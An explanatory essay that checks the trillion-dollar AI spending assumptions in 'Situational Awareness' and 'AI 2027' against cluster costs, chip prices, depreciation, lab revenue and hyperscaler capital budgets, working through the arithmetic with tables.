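# Can the money in AI scenarios be raised? Capital spending tested against revenue and financing

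## What AI scenarios assume about money

An artificial intelligence (AI) scenario is a dated story of which systems appear, what they can do, and how companies and governments respond. Two detailed examples are "Situational Awareness", an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and "AI 2027", which a team of five published in April 2025. Both describe AI systems that match human experts and then surpass them within a few years, and both assume that by 2027 the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on chips and data centers. Their dates depend on whether anyone can raise that much money as well as on whether the technology would work.

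### Why a dated story implies a bill

A scenario in which a model of a certain ability arrives in a certain month also assumes that somebody has paid for the chips beforehand. Models tend to perform better when developers train them with more computing power, a regularity that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Computing power comes from specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Forecasters often count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The buildings, cooling and power equipment around the chips also cost money. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware.

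The link between capability and computing power is looser than the other two. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. A bigger cluster (a set of chips connected so that they can train one model together) also doesn't guarantee a better model. Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built a very large one to train GPT-4's successor. Lockwood, who supported a training run of this kind at Microsoft, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that the resulting model "wasn't very good".

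That experience is stronger evidence against ever-larger single clusters than against spending on chips in general. Developers also need chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers. In Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the leading company starts no large new pre-training run (the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text) in 2027, but its computing bill still rises to $100 billion that year.

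### Two scenarios, each with a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner once worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. His essay extrapolates past trends in computing power and algorithms to models that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he writes that total AI investment "could be north of $1T annually by 2027". He puts investment in 2024 at roughly $150 billion and assumes that it doubles every year, which gives $1.2 trillion after three years. He thought the main obstacles at the time, at least for training clusters, were electricity and land rather than willingness to spend. His judgment on this point should be discounted somewhat because he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, loosely, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.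 Axios pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he was not a disinterested party. He ends the chapter by hinting that shares in Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC were still too cheap.

AI 2027 is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain's systems take over coding in March 2027 and speed up the company's own research. In October the story splits into an ending where the company slows down and one where the race continues. In the racing ending, OpenBrain's systems are far better than any person at every intellectual task by December.

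The headline sum comes from Dean's supplement, which projects that total spending on AI data centers will reach $1 trillion in 2027. Two bottlenecks, advanced packaging (joining processors to memory) and the fast memory itself, limit how many chips the industry can make, and Dean estimates output in 2027 at 60 million H100e. At about $15,000 each, data center included, those chips would cost $900 billion, close to the figure in his table. Dean does expect AI developers' revenue to keep demand growing, but neither he nor Aschenbrenner based his total on what lenders and shareholders could supply.

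Neither trillion-dollar figure is a firm prediction. In a note added in November 2025, the AI 2027 team explained that 2027 was its modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that its members' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a detailed story offers specific hypotheses even when any one of them is unlikely. A shortage of money that delayed events from 2027 to 2030 would therefore contradict the story as written but leave much of the team's broader forecast intact.

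### The accounts of a small company

Arguments about paying for AI use a few accounting terms, illustrated here with an invented company, Alder, which buys servers and rents them to other firms. In January Alder pays $12 million for new machines. This is its capital expenditure, or capex, the money it spends in a year on long-lived assets. Over the year its customers pay $10 million, and Alder spends $6 million on wages, electricity and rent. The remaining $4 million is its operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in before capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, here $4 million minus $12 million, or minus $8 million.

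Unless Alder has savings, it must raise the $8 million from others. It can take on debt, which it must repay with interest however business goes, or sell equity, meaning shares in the company. Shareholders have no right to repayment, but the existing owners give up part of all future profits.

Alder can report a profit in a year when it ran $8 million short of cash, because accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life instead of charging it all to the year of purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the servers last four years, depreciation is $3 million a year and Alder's profit before interest and tax is $1 million ($10 million minus $6 million minus $3 million). The cash shortfall and the profit are both correct, but the profit depends on a guess about how long servers stay useful. If they lasted six years, depreciation would fall to $2 million a year and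 the profit would double.

The usable life of AI chips is hard to guess because better chips keep arriving. Dean assumes about four years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, instead mark chips down in line with price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, so a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in a year. At that rate, Alder's servers would lose $3.3 million in value in the first year, and Alder's profit would shrink to $0.7 million.

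Revenue figures can also mislead, because AI developers often announce run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. If Alder is growing quickly and takes in $1.5 million in December, its run-rate is $18 million, even though it earned $10 million over the year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion in May 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Its formula, which Willison quotes from Reuters Breakingviews, multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times monthly subscriptions. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in revenue for the first six months of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. By November the run-rate was $81 billion, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to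 an $81 Billion Run Rate*, and the same filing included a warning that growth may slow. A run-rate is a fair measure of a company's current pace of sales but a poor measure of the cash it has already received to pay for chips.

The largest real buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the greatest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (December 2025) reported a forecast that their combined capital expenditure would exceed $600 billion in 2026, with about three quarters of it for AI. It also reported that they were borrowing more and more to cover the spending that their own cash could not. Their balance sheets were still very strong, unlike Alder's.

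### A run, a cluster and a year

People use "cost of AI" to mean at least three different things, and the figures differ by orders of magnitude. Estimates from around March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, show the range.

| Sum | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The value that the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million for GPT-4 (Cottier and colleagues) |
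| One cluster | The price of the hardware, bought outright | $800 million for GPT-4's (Cottier and colleagues) |
| The world's AI investment in a year | All AI chips and data centers, for every company and purpose | $110 billion in 2023 (Dean) |

A training run costs less than the cluster it uses because the owner can use the cluster for something else when the run ends after a few months. Cottier and colleagues therefore charge the run only for the value that the chips lose in that time. At their rate, a cluster loses about 8 percent of its value in three months. They also reduce the hardware's starting value to account for its age when the run begins.

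Aschenbrenner considers the cost of a training run the wrong number for planning. Many people put GPT-4's at $100 million, based on three months' rent, but nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments and failed attempts. He estimates that the cluster cost about $500 million. Cottier's team instead estimates the cost of a run, which matters to a company deciding whether a model will pay for itself, but whoever has to raise the money up front needs to know the cost of the cluster.

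Confusing the cost of a training run, the cost of a cluster and total world investment leads to large errors. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, a thousandth of world investment that year in the two scenarios. Both figures can be right because the world total covers many clusters at many companies, including all the chips that run finished models for customers. The "trillion-dollar cluster" in Aschenbrenner's chapter title is a single installation, which he places around 2030.

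AI 2027 also has a figure that is easy to misread. Its dashboard for late 2026 shows "Global AI capex" of $1 trillion, but the small print defines this as the cost of all the computing power then in use, which companies had bought over several years. Dean's table gives $600 billion for purchases in 2026 alone.

Totals from outside the scenarios need the same care. Goldman Sachs cites market estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years, or $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. The $1 trillion in Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* is a yearly figure for the United States alone, but it covers data centers and all spending on software and computers, much of which would have happened without an AI boom.

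### Testing the assumption

Testing whether the money can support a scenario takes three steps. The first is to work out how much money the scenario needs by a given date, which may be less than its most striking figure. Aschenbrenner thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will be enough for AGI. A leading company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's spending. Dean projects that it will rise fortyfold by December 2027, about tenfold from growth in the world's stock of chips and about fourfold from the company's larger share.

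The money could come from hyperscalers using cash from their existing businesses, customers who buy AI services, lenders, shareholders, suppliers that finance their own customers, and governments. It is hard to avoid counting the same dollar twice. For example, Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI. The purchase is capital expenditure for Microsoft, while the rent is a running cost for OpenAI and revenue for Microsoft. Adding the purchase to the rent would count one investment in chips twice.

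The last step is to estimate how far a funding shortfall would push back the scenario's date. Suppose a scenario needs $1 trillion of chips and data centers in 2027 and investors supply only $700 billion. Dean expects price-performance to improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so $700 billion in 2028 would buy nearly as much computing power as $1 trillion would have bought in 2027 (0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98). By this rough estimate, the shortfall causes a delay of about a year. The delay would be longer if funding also fell short the following year, or if investors stopped investing altogether.

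There are three main views on whether revenue and financing can support the spending. Aschenbrenner expects revenue to cover it, because each tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself when he wrote. Others expect spending growth to slow. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, a forecaster who worked on its timeline model expected growth in computing power to slow around 2029, partly because investment could not keep growing at the same pace. The third view is that spending will outrun earnings. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives this some support, since market analysts could not yet connect AI investment to "appreciable returns", although demand for computing capacity still exceeded supply. The three views differ on how fast revenue will grow, how long chips will keep their value, how much outside investors will provide before profits arrive, and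 whether a shortfall would slow spending gradually or stop it abruptly.

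## How the cost of a trillion-dollar cluster is worked out

The most expensive single item in either scenario is the training cluster that Aschenbrenner expects around 2030, at more than $1 trillion. He gets this figure by extending a trend from the cluster that trained GPT-4. His numbers are rough, as he says, but he gives enough of his inputs for a reader to redo the arithmetic and compare the result with what builders paid in 2025 and 2026.

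### From GPT-4 to 100 million chips

Situational Awareness starts from public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so the cluster amounted to roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Aschenbrenner first estimates the cost from rent. At about $1 per A100-hour, renting the 25,000 chips for two to three years comes to $440 million to $660 million. He then estimates it from the purchase price. At $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million, which he doubles because chips are only about half the cost of a cluster. The rest goes to networking, the building, cooling, power and maintenance. Both methods give a total of around $500 million, or $50,000 per H100e including these other costs.

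He then assumes that the largest cluster grows about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years, and that it needs 1 kilowatt of power per H100e.

| Year | H100e in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
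| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

At $50,000 each, 100 million H100e would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that price-performance improves by roughly 35 percent a year. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030, that divides the price of computing power by about six (1.35⁶ = 6.05), and the cluster costs $0.83 trillion. If the improvement is counted from 2022, the year of GPT-4's cluster, the price falls elevenfold over eight years and the cluster costs $0.45 trillion.

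Starting the price decline in 2024 fits Aschenbrenner's inputs better than starting it in 2022. His $25,000 is the price of an H100, which buyers were installing in 2023 and 2024, and he thinks the step from the A100 to the H100 did little for computing power per dollar. Microsoft's Fairwater data center also supports the later start. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that it would cost upwards of $100 billion and hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s once fully running in September 2027, or about $20,000 per H100e. Aschenbrenner's $50,000, reduced at his rate from 2024, comes to $20,300 in 2027; reduced from 2022, it comes to $11,200. Fairwater could end up costing well above $100 billion, so the match may be less close than these figures suggest, but it is close enough to reject the $0.45 trillion total that follows from the 2022 start.

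### Growth matters more than price

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at Aschenbrenner's values, shows how much the $0.83 trillion depends on each.

| Input | His value | Cost in 2030 with a lower value | Cost in 2030 with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the cluster, in orders of magnitude | 0.5 | $0.13 trillion (0.4) | $5.2 trillion (0.6) |
| Yearly gain in price-performance | 35% | $1.3 trillion (25%) | $0.54 trillion (45%) |
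| Price of an H100 | $25,000 | $0.66 trillion ($20,000) | $0.99 trillion ($30,000) |
| Chips' share of the cluster's cost | 50% | $1.0 trillion (40%) | $0.69 trillion (60%) |

Raising the chip price by a fifth raises the cluster's cost by a fifth, but raising the growth rate by a fifth multiplies the cost by six, because the difference compounds over eight years. The dispute over whether a trillion-dollar cluster will exist by 2030 is therefore mostly about how fast clusters grow rather than what chips cost.

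The evidence on growth has shifted. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 systems, which found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months, or grew by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The study put the cost of a future cluster at as much as $200 billion, not far from the $0.13 trillion in the table. Epoch AI separately estimated that the hardware cost of the leading machine had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year since 2019, reaching over $7 billion in June 2025 for Colossus, the cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Five more years at that pace would bring the cost to about $170 billion.

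Recent construction has been faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. The leading sites had about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, and Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026. Aschenbrenner's table gives 100,000 for 2024 and 1 million for 2026, so he was right about size up to 2026. Reaching his 2030 figure would take another hundredfold increase in four years. The faster trend is also measured over a short period, and a large site may serve customers instead of training one model.

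### The price list in AI 2027

Dean's table gives yearly chip output, the price per H100e and world spending, but not the cost of a single cluster. The price per H100e falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, so compute per dollar improves by about 39 percent a year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate.

Multiplying chips by price doesn't give the figures in Dean's spending column. In 2025, 11 million H100e at $25,000 each come to $275 billion, but the column has $400 billion. According to Dean's end notes, the price covers only servers and networking, even though its row is labeled "total cost of ownership". The spending column also includes cooling, power and the rest of the building's equipment. Dividing spending by chips therefore gives a price with everything included, which can be compared with Aschenbrenner's.

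| Year | Chips × hardware price | Dean's total spending | Data center's share of the total | Dean's full price per H100e | Aschenbrenner's full price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $200 billion | $270 billion | 26% | $54,000 | $50,000 |
| 2025 | $275 billion | $400 billion | 31% | $36,000 | $37,000 |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | 17% | $24,000 | $27,000 |
| 2027 | $900 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | $17,000 | $20,000 |

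The two forecasts agree closely until 2026 and then diverge, because the data center's share in Dean's figures shrinks to a tenth. Builders' accounts show a much larger share. Alphabet put 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and 35 percent into data centers, according to the earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a breakdown by the investment bank Bernstein, which attributes close to one-third of the total to mechanical and electrical systems alone. Microsoft (2026) told investors that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the first quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts that share at three-quarters by the third quarter, partly because memory and storage had become more expensive.

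If data centers take a quarter to a third of total spending, Dean's $900 billion of hardware in 2027 implies a total of $1.2 trillion to $1.35 trillion. His power figures also imply a total above $1 trillion. Sixty million H100e at 550 watts each require 33 gigawatts, and data centers of that capacity could not plausibly be built for the $100 billion his table leaves for them. With a quarter to a third going to data centers, his $1 trillion would buy 44 million to 50 million H100e at his own hardware price. That shortfall would affect the scenario's dates only if money limited the build-out before chip production did.

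His average also covers large differences between buyers. He estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent $39,000 on servers for each H100e it acquired, while Google spent $22,000. Google spent less because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. The difference between the two prices equals about two years of progress at 35 percent a year.

### What a gigawatt costs

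A separate check is to start from electricity and estimate the cost of filling one gigawatt of server power with current chips and housing them. Epoch AI put this at $44 billion. Its later model, summarized in *The finances of AI*, gives $38 billion for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers. The model that Lee and Greenbaum (2026) built for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute in *Tracking Trillions* assumes $80,500 for each chip of Nvidia's newer Rubin generation with its share of the server, 3,000 watts per chip, $15 million of construction per megawatt, and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power plants. At that wattage, one gigawatt holds about 333,000 chips.

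| Estimate for one gigawatt of server power | Servers and networking | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | about $24 billion | about $14 billion | $38 billion |
| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | $27 billion | $18 billion | $45 billion |

(The split in the middle row follows from Epoch AI's yearly cost figures.) The totals are close even though the chips belong to different generations, because a gigawatt costs about the same with each generation while doing more computing. If a Rubin chip does the work of six H100s, as Dean projected, Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions come to about $22,000 per H100e, including buildings and power. That is close to both Fairwater's price and Aschenbrenner's trend.

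Aschenbrenner's power column fits much less well. One trillion dollars for 100 gigawatts is $10 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's typical figure is about $30 billion, even counting all the power a site draws, including cooling. The gap arises because Aschenbrenner lets the price of an H100e fall over eight years but holds its power at 1 kilowatt, although newer chips do more work per watt as well as per dollar. Dean assumes that power efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that rate, his 550 watts per H100e in 2027 would fall to about 275 watts in 2030, and 100 million H100e would need about 27 gigawatts. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $0.8 trillion, almost the same as the chip-by-chip result.

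A cluster equivalent to 100 million H100s would cost a little under a trillion dollars, while a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about three trillion. Aschenbrenner leans somewhat toward the larger one, since he writes that if efficiency jumped unexpectedly, companies would use the same power and get more computing out of it. He thinks $100 billion will probably be enough for AGI. That amount buys about 3 gigawatts at today's prices.

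Lee and Greenbaum expect the price of buildings to rise. Ordinary cloud data centers cost around $10 million per megawatt, while those for the next AI systems cost $15 million to $20 million because the racks are denser and need liquid cooling and heavier power supplies. Going from $15 million to $20 million adds $5 billion, or 11 percent, to the cost of a one-gigawatt cluster. Their $7.6 trillion total for 2026 to 2031 depends most on the assumed working life of chips, which determines how often owners must replace them but doesn't affect a cluster's initial cost. Because their totals start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales, the model can be used to estimate what it takes to house and power those chips, but not whether there will be demand for them.

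### When components get more expensive

Both scenarios have the price of computing falling smoothly each year, but part of that price rose in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the fast memory Dean named as a bottleneck went from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. Component spending by the main chip designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

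Those sums cover only the chips, and they are small next to the hundreds of billions that buyers spent. One reason is Nvidia's gross margin, which Lee and Greenbaum put at roughly 75 percent on data-center chips. The effect of higher memory prices therefore depends on whether Nvidia keeps that margin. For example, a chip that sells for $100 might cost $25 to make, including $16 for memory. If memory doubles in price and Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, the chip sells for $116. If Nvidia keeps its 75 percent margin, the chip sells for $164.

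Buyers have started to report how much higher component prices add to their spending. In July, Amazon raised its capital expenditure plan for 2026 by about $20 billion, to $220 billion. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company blamed memory alone, while *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) mentions memory among other components. Microsoft told investors in April that higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend in the calendar year (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Around a tenth of the planned spending therefore covers higher prices and adds no computing capacity.

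A 10 percent rise cancels about four months of improvement at 35 percent a year. Lee and Greenbaum think swings in memory prices matter little for the size of the build-out, because they expect new factories to bring prices back down and because 25 percent more or less memory on each chip changed their total only modestly. That is reasonable for a six-year total, although they published it before Amazon's revision. In a scenario whose events are a few months apart, a four-month delay is noticeable, and a longer shortage would reduce the 35 percent rate itself. Aschenbrenner wrote that chips might become more expensive if supply ran very short.

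### Who pays, and when

The owner of a one-gigawatt site must raise about $38 billion before the site earns anything, while a lab that rents it pays by the year. To convert the upfront cost into a yearly one, Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the purchase price that an owner has to collect each year to get the money back with interest. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, which cost about $24 billion, and 0.13 for the longer-lived building, which costs about $14 billion. That gives $5.8 billion and $1.8 billion a year. Electricity, staff and other running costs add $0.9 billion, for a total of $8.5 billion a year. A tenant would pay that plus the owner's profit.

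Dean's leading company uses an average of 4 million H100e in 2026, which would cost about $96 billion to buy at his full price for that year, but he puts its computing bill at $40 billion in one table and $30 billion in another. The cloud company that owns the machines has already paid the full price and recovers it through years of rent, usually backed by the lab's promise to keep paying. Dean expects the leading company to own data centers too from late 2026, spending about $90 billion on them.

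Hyperscalers also rent data centers. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns a 20 percent share of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

Even an owner pays for a trillion-dollar cluster over several years. Suppose one company follows Aschenbrenner's trend and keeps every chip it buys. It has 10 million H100e in 2028, adds 22 million in 2029 and adds 68 million in 2030. At his falling prices, it spends about $150 billion on the first batch, $240 billion on the second and $565 billion on the third. The total is $955 billion, a bit more than the $830 billion it would cost to buy everything at 2030 prices, but the company never spends more than $565 billion in one year.

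Only part of the cost can be spread over earlier years, because a cluster that triples in size every year gets two-thirds of its chips in the final year. A builder can pay for land and buildings earlier. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so the buildings for a 2030 cluster would have to go up in 2028 or 2029, before its owner knew what the previous cluster had earned.

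## The view that revenue will pay for the build-out

People who hold this view expect customers to supply most of the money. They expect each generation of models to earn more than it cost, which will convince companies and their lenders to pay for a larger one. Aschenbrenner made the argument in 2024, AI 2027 added yearly figures, and two economists have since tried to infer a similar expectation from the hyperscalers' budgets.

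### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner judges that every tenfold increase in AI investment up to 2024 had paid off. GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million by his estimate, and Microsoft and OpenAI were soon earning billions of dollars a year from AI. That is a short record, though, and comparing revenue with the price of a cluster leaves out the cost of running the model for customers.

He also expects revenue to keep growing very fast. OpenAI's revenue run-rate doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and at that pace it would grow sixteenfold in two years. Over two years, he projects that the largest cluster will grow tenfold in computing power but only about 5.5-fold in cost, because chips get cheaper, and that world AI investment will grow fourfold. If those trends hold, revenue will catch up with investment even if it starts far below it, so a shortfall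 in one year is weak evidence against his view.

OpenAI's growth turned out slightly slower. Epoch AI (2025) found that its revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, or 3.2-fold a year, which is a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 billion in May 2027, compared with October 2026 if it doubled every six months.

The $100 billion mark is important to Aschenbrenner because he thinks reaching it would lead to much larger investment. He expected one of the big technology companies to reach a $100 billion run-rate from AI around the middle of 2026. A third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers would be enough if each paid $100 a month for an AI add-on. AI would then be the main source of growth for the largest American companies, their share prices would climb, and each would put hundreds of billions more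 into chips and data centers. He expected corporate bond sales of several hundred billion dollars to follow. Lenders and shareholders therefore still help fund the build-out in his account, but only after they have seen the revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was still $81 billion in November 2026, somewhat behind his schedule.

Beyond $100 billion, he relies on wages. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he argues that a system able to do even part of their work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, puts all human wages at around $50 trillion a year. If developers charged a third of the wages they replaced, they could earn $1 trillion by replacing $3 trillion in wages, a fairly small 6 percent of the total. But they may not be able to charge that much. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition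 pushes the price toward the cost of running them, and employers keep most of the savings.

Aschenbrenner mainly argues that AI will earn the money for the build-out. He also thinks governments would pay if private investors did not, and he cites railways and telecoms as precedents for investment on this scale.

### The accounts of OpenBrain

AI 2027 puts numbers on the same idea. Dean's supplement projects revenue and computing costs for OpenBrain, the story's leading company, using OpenAI's reported figures for the early years.

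| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue minus compute cost | Compute cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | −$0.8 billion | 180% |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion | 150% |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | −$2 billion | 114% |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion | 89% |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 71% |

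From 2026 OpenBrain's revenue covers its compute costs, because revenue grows a little more than threefold a year while those costs grow 2.5-fold. If revenue had also grown 2.5-fold a year after 2025, it would have reached $35 billion in 2026 and $88 billion in 2027, too little to cover compute costs in either year.

The surplus is smaller than the table suggests because it doesn't account for salaries or any other costs. Dean's quarterly figures for 2027 also add up to $120 billion of computing rather than $100 billion, which would halve that year's surplus. OpenBrain spends $90 billion on its own data centers, twice its combined surplus for 2026 and 2027. Even the story's most successful company can cover its running costs but has to raise outside money to build data centers.

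Most of the $1 trillion that the world spends in 2027 comes from companies other than OpenBrain. Dean gives OpenBrain 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of that year. If everyone else earned as much per chip, the industry's revenue would be roughly $700 billion to $930 billion. Dean gives no such total, and some chip owners, such as Meta, use their chips mainly to sell advertising.

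The view also rests on a less obvious assumption, that margins will rise. Dean expects the leader to cut the share of its computing that serves customers from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent by the end of 2027, because it needs the rest for research. Applying those shares to his spending figures gives about $1.8 billion of computing for customers in 2024 and about $20 billion in 2027, so each dollar spent on serving customers brings in about $2 of revenue in 2024 and about $7 in 2027. A company with a long lead might sustain such margins. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own team, puts the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Price competition has already started. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts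 and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### Where the $100 billion comes from

The revenue projection has a second source besides extrapolation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, worked out how a leading developer could reach a revenue run-rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2027. It first looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to reach that level, and found that the record time was falling by about 40 percent a decade. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever, but in line with that trend. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* then splits the total by type of customer.

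| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Business software and assistants | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6-fold |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125-fold |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14-fold |

FutureSearch's text rounds the total up further, to $99 billion. Agents here are systems that do all or most of a job with little supervision. FutureSearch has them working as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, programmers and researchers. They bring in two-thirds of the revenue, up from almost nothing two years earlier, and without them the total would be $32 billion.

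The projection therefore holds only if capable agents arrive on the story's schedule. FutureSearch names continued progress in AI's abilities as its critical assumption, and Dean warns that his sections on the leader's use of computing and its earnings are far more conditional on the story than his chip forecast. Posting on LessWrong as romeo, he wrote that $140 billion might be conservative for a world with the scenario's AI systems, but agreed that it was not a good median forecast for the actual world. FutureSearch was also much more cautious outside the story. OpenAI was then projecting $125 billion by 2029, which FutureSearch called "highly implausible in practice" in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*. In a separate forecast for 2027, FutureSearch gave a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's run-rate would be $11 billion or less.

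A critic on LessWrong accepted the scenario's AI capabilities but doubted its revenue. The critic argued that large companies often take longer to sign a software contract than OpenBrain's lead over its rivals lasts, and that the managers who choose the software seldom judge it well or use it themselves. FutureSearch's comparison with Google, Facebook and TikTok, which grew through free consumer products, may be a poor guide to such sales.

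Revenue has held up better than this criticism implied. The AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's run-rate was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the story, although overall AI progress was at about 65 percent of the story's pace. OpenAI's valuation was behind schedule, which matters because a higher valuation lets a company raise more money for each share it sells. In November 2026, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) gave a median forecast of about $95 billion for OpenAI's run-rate by mid-2027, with a range of $64 billion to $145 billion. The median is almost exactly the level FutureSearch once thought would require an AI takeoff.

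The scenario was roughly right about revenue but much too optimistic about what would be left after costs. It has the leading company, OpenBrain, earning slightly more than it spends on computing in 2026. OpenAI, the model for OpenBrain, had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. FutureSearch expects a net loss of about $64 billion for the year, though much of that is non-cash accounting charges.

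### What the hyperscalers' budgets imply

Revenue forecasts can be wishful. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead infer what companies expect from what they have already decided to spend, a method called revealed preference. A company that wants to make money buys equipment only while it expects the next machine to pay for itself. If Amazon and Microsoft suddenly buy far more machines, they must expect each machine to produce more than before.

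In the model, the amount of equipment a company should own is proportional to its productivity, so a company that expects to become twice as productive wants twice as much. The calculation then runs as follows. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022. Assuming that a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion only replaced it, they owned $620 billion of equipment. The economists estimate that the five will spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Let B be the factor by which productivity, and hence the desired stock, has risen. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old stock and buy enough to reach the new one, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new one:

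620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75 × B) = 2,452

This gives B = 2.69, meaning the companies are investing as though AI had made this part of their business about 2.7 times as productive. If the true gain is smaller, the investment loses money. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of the rate of return that investors demand, as long as that rate has not changed. A 2.69-fold gain would raise the AI sector's yearly output from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027.

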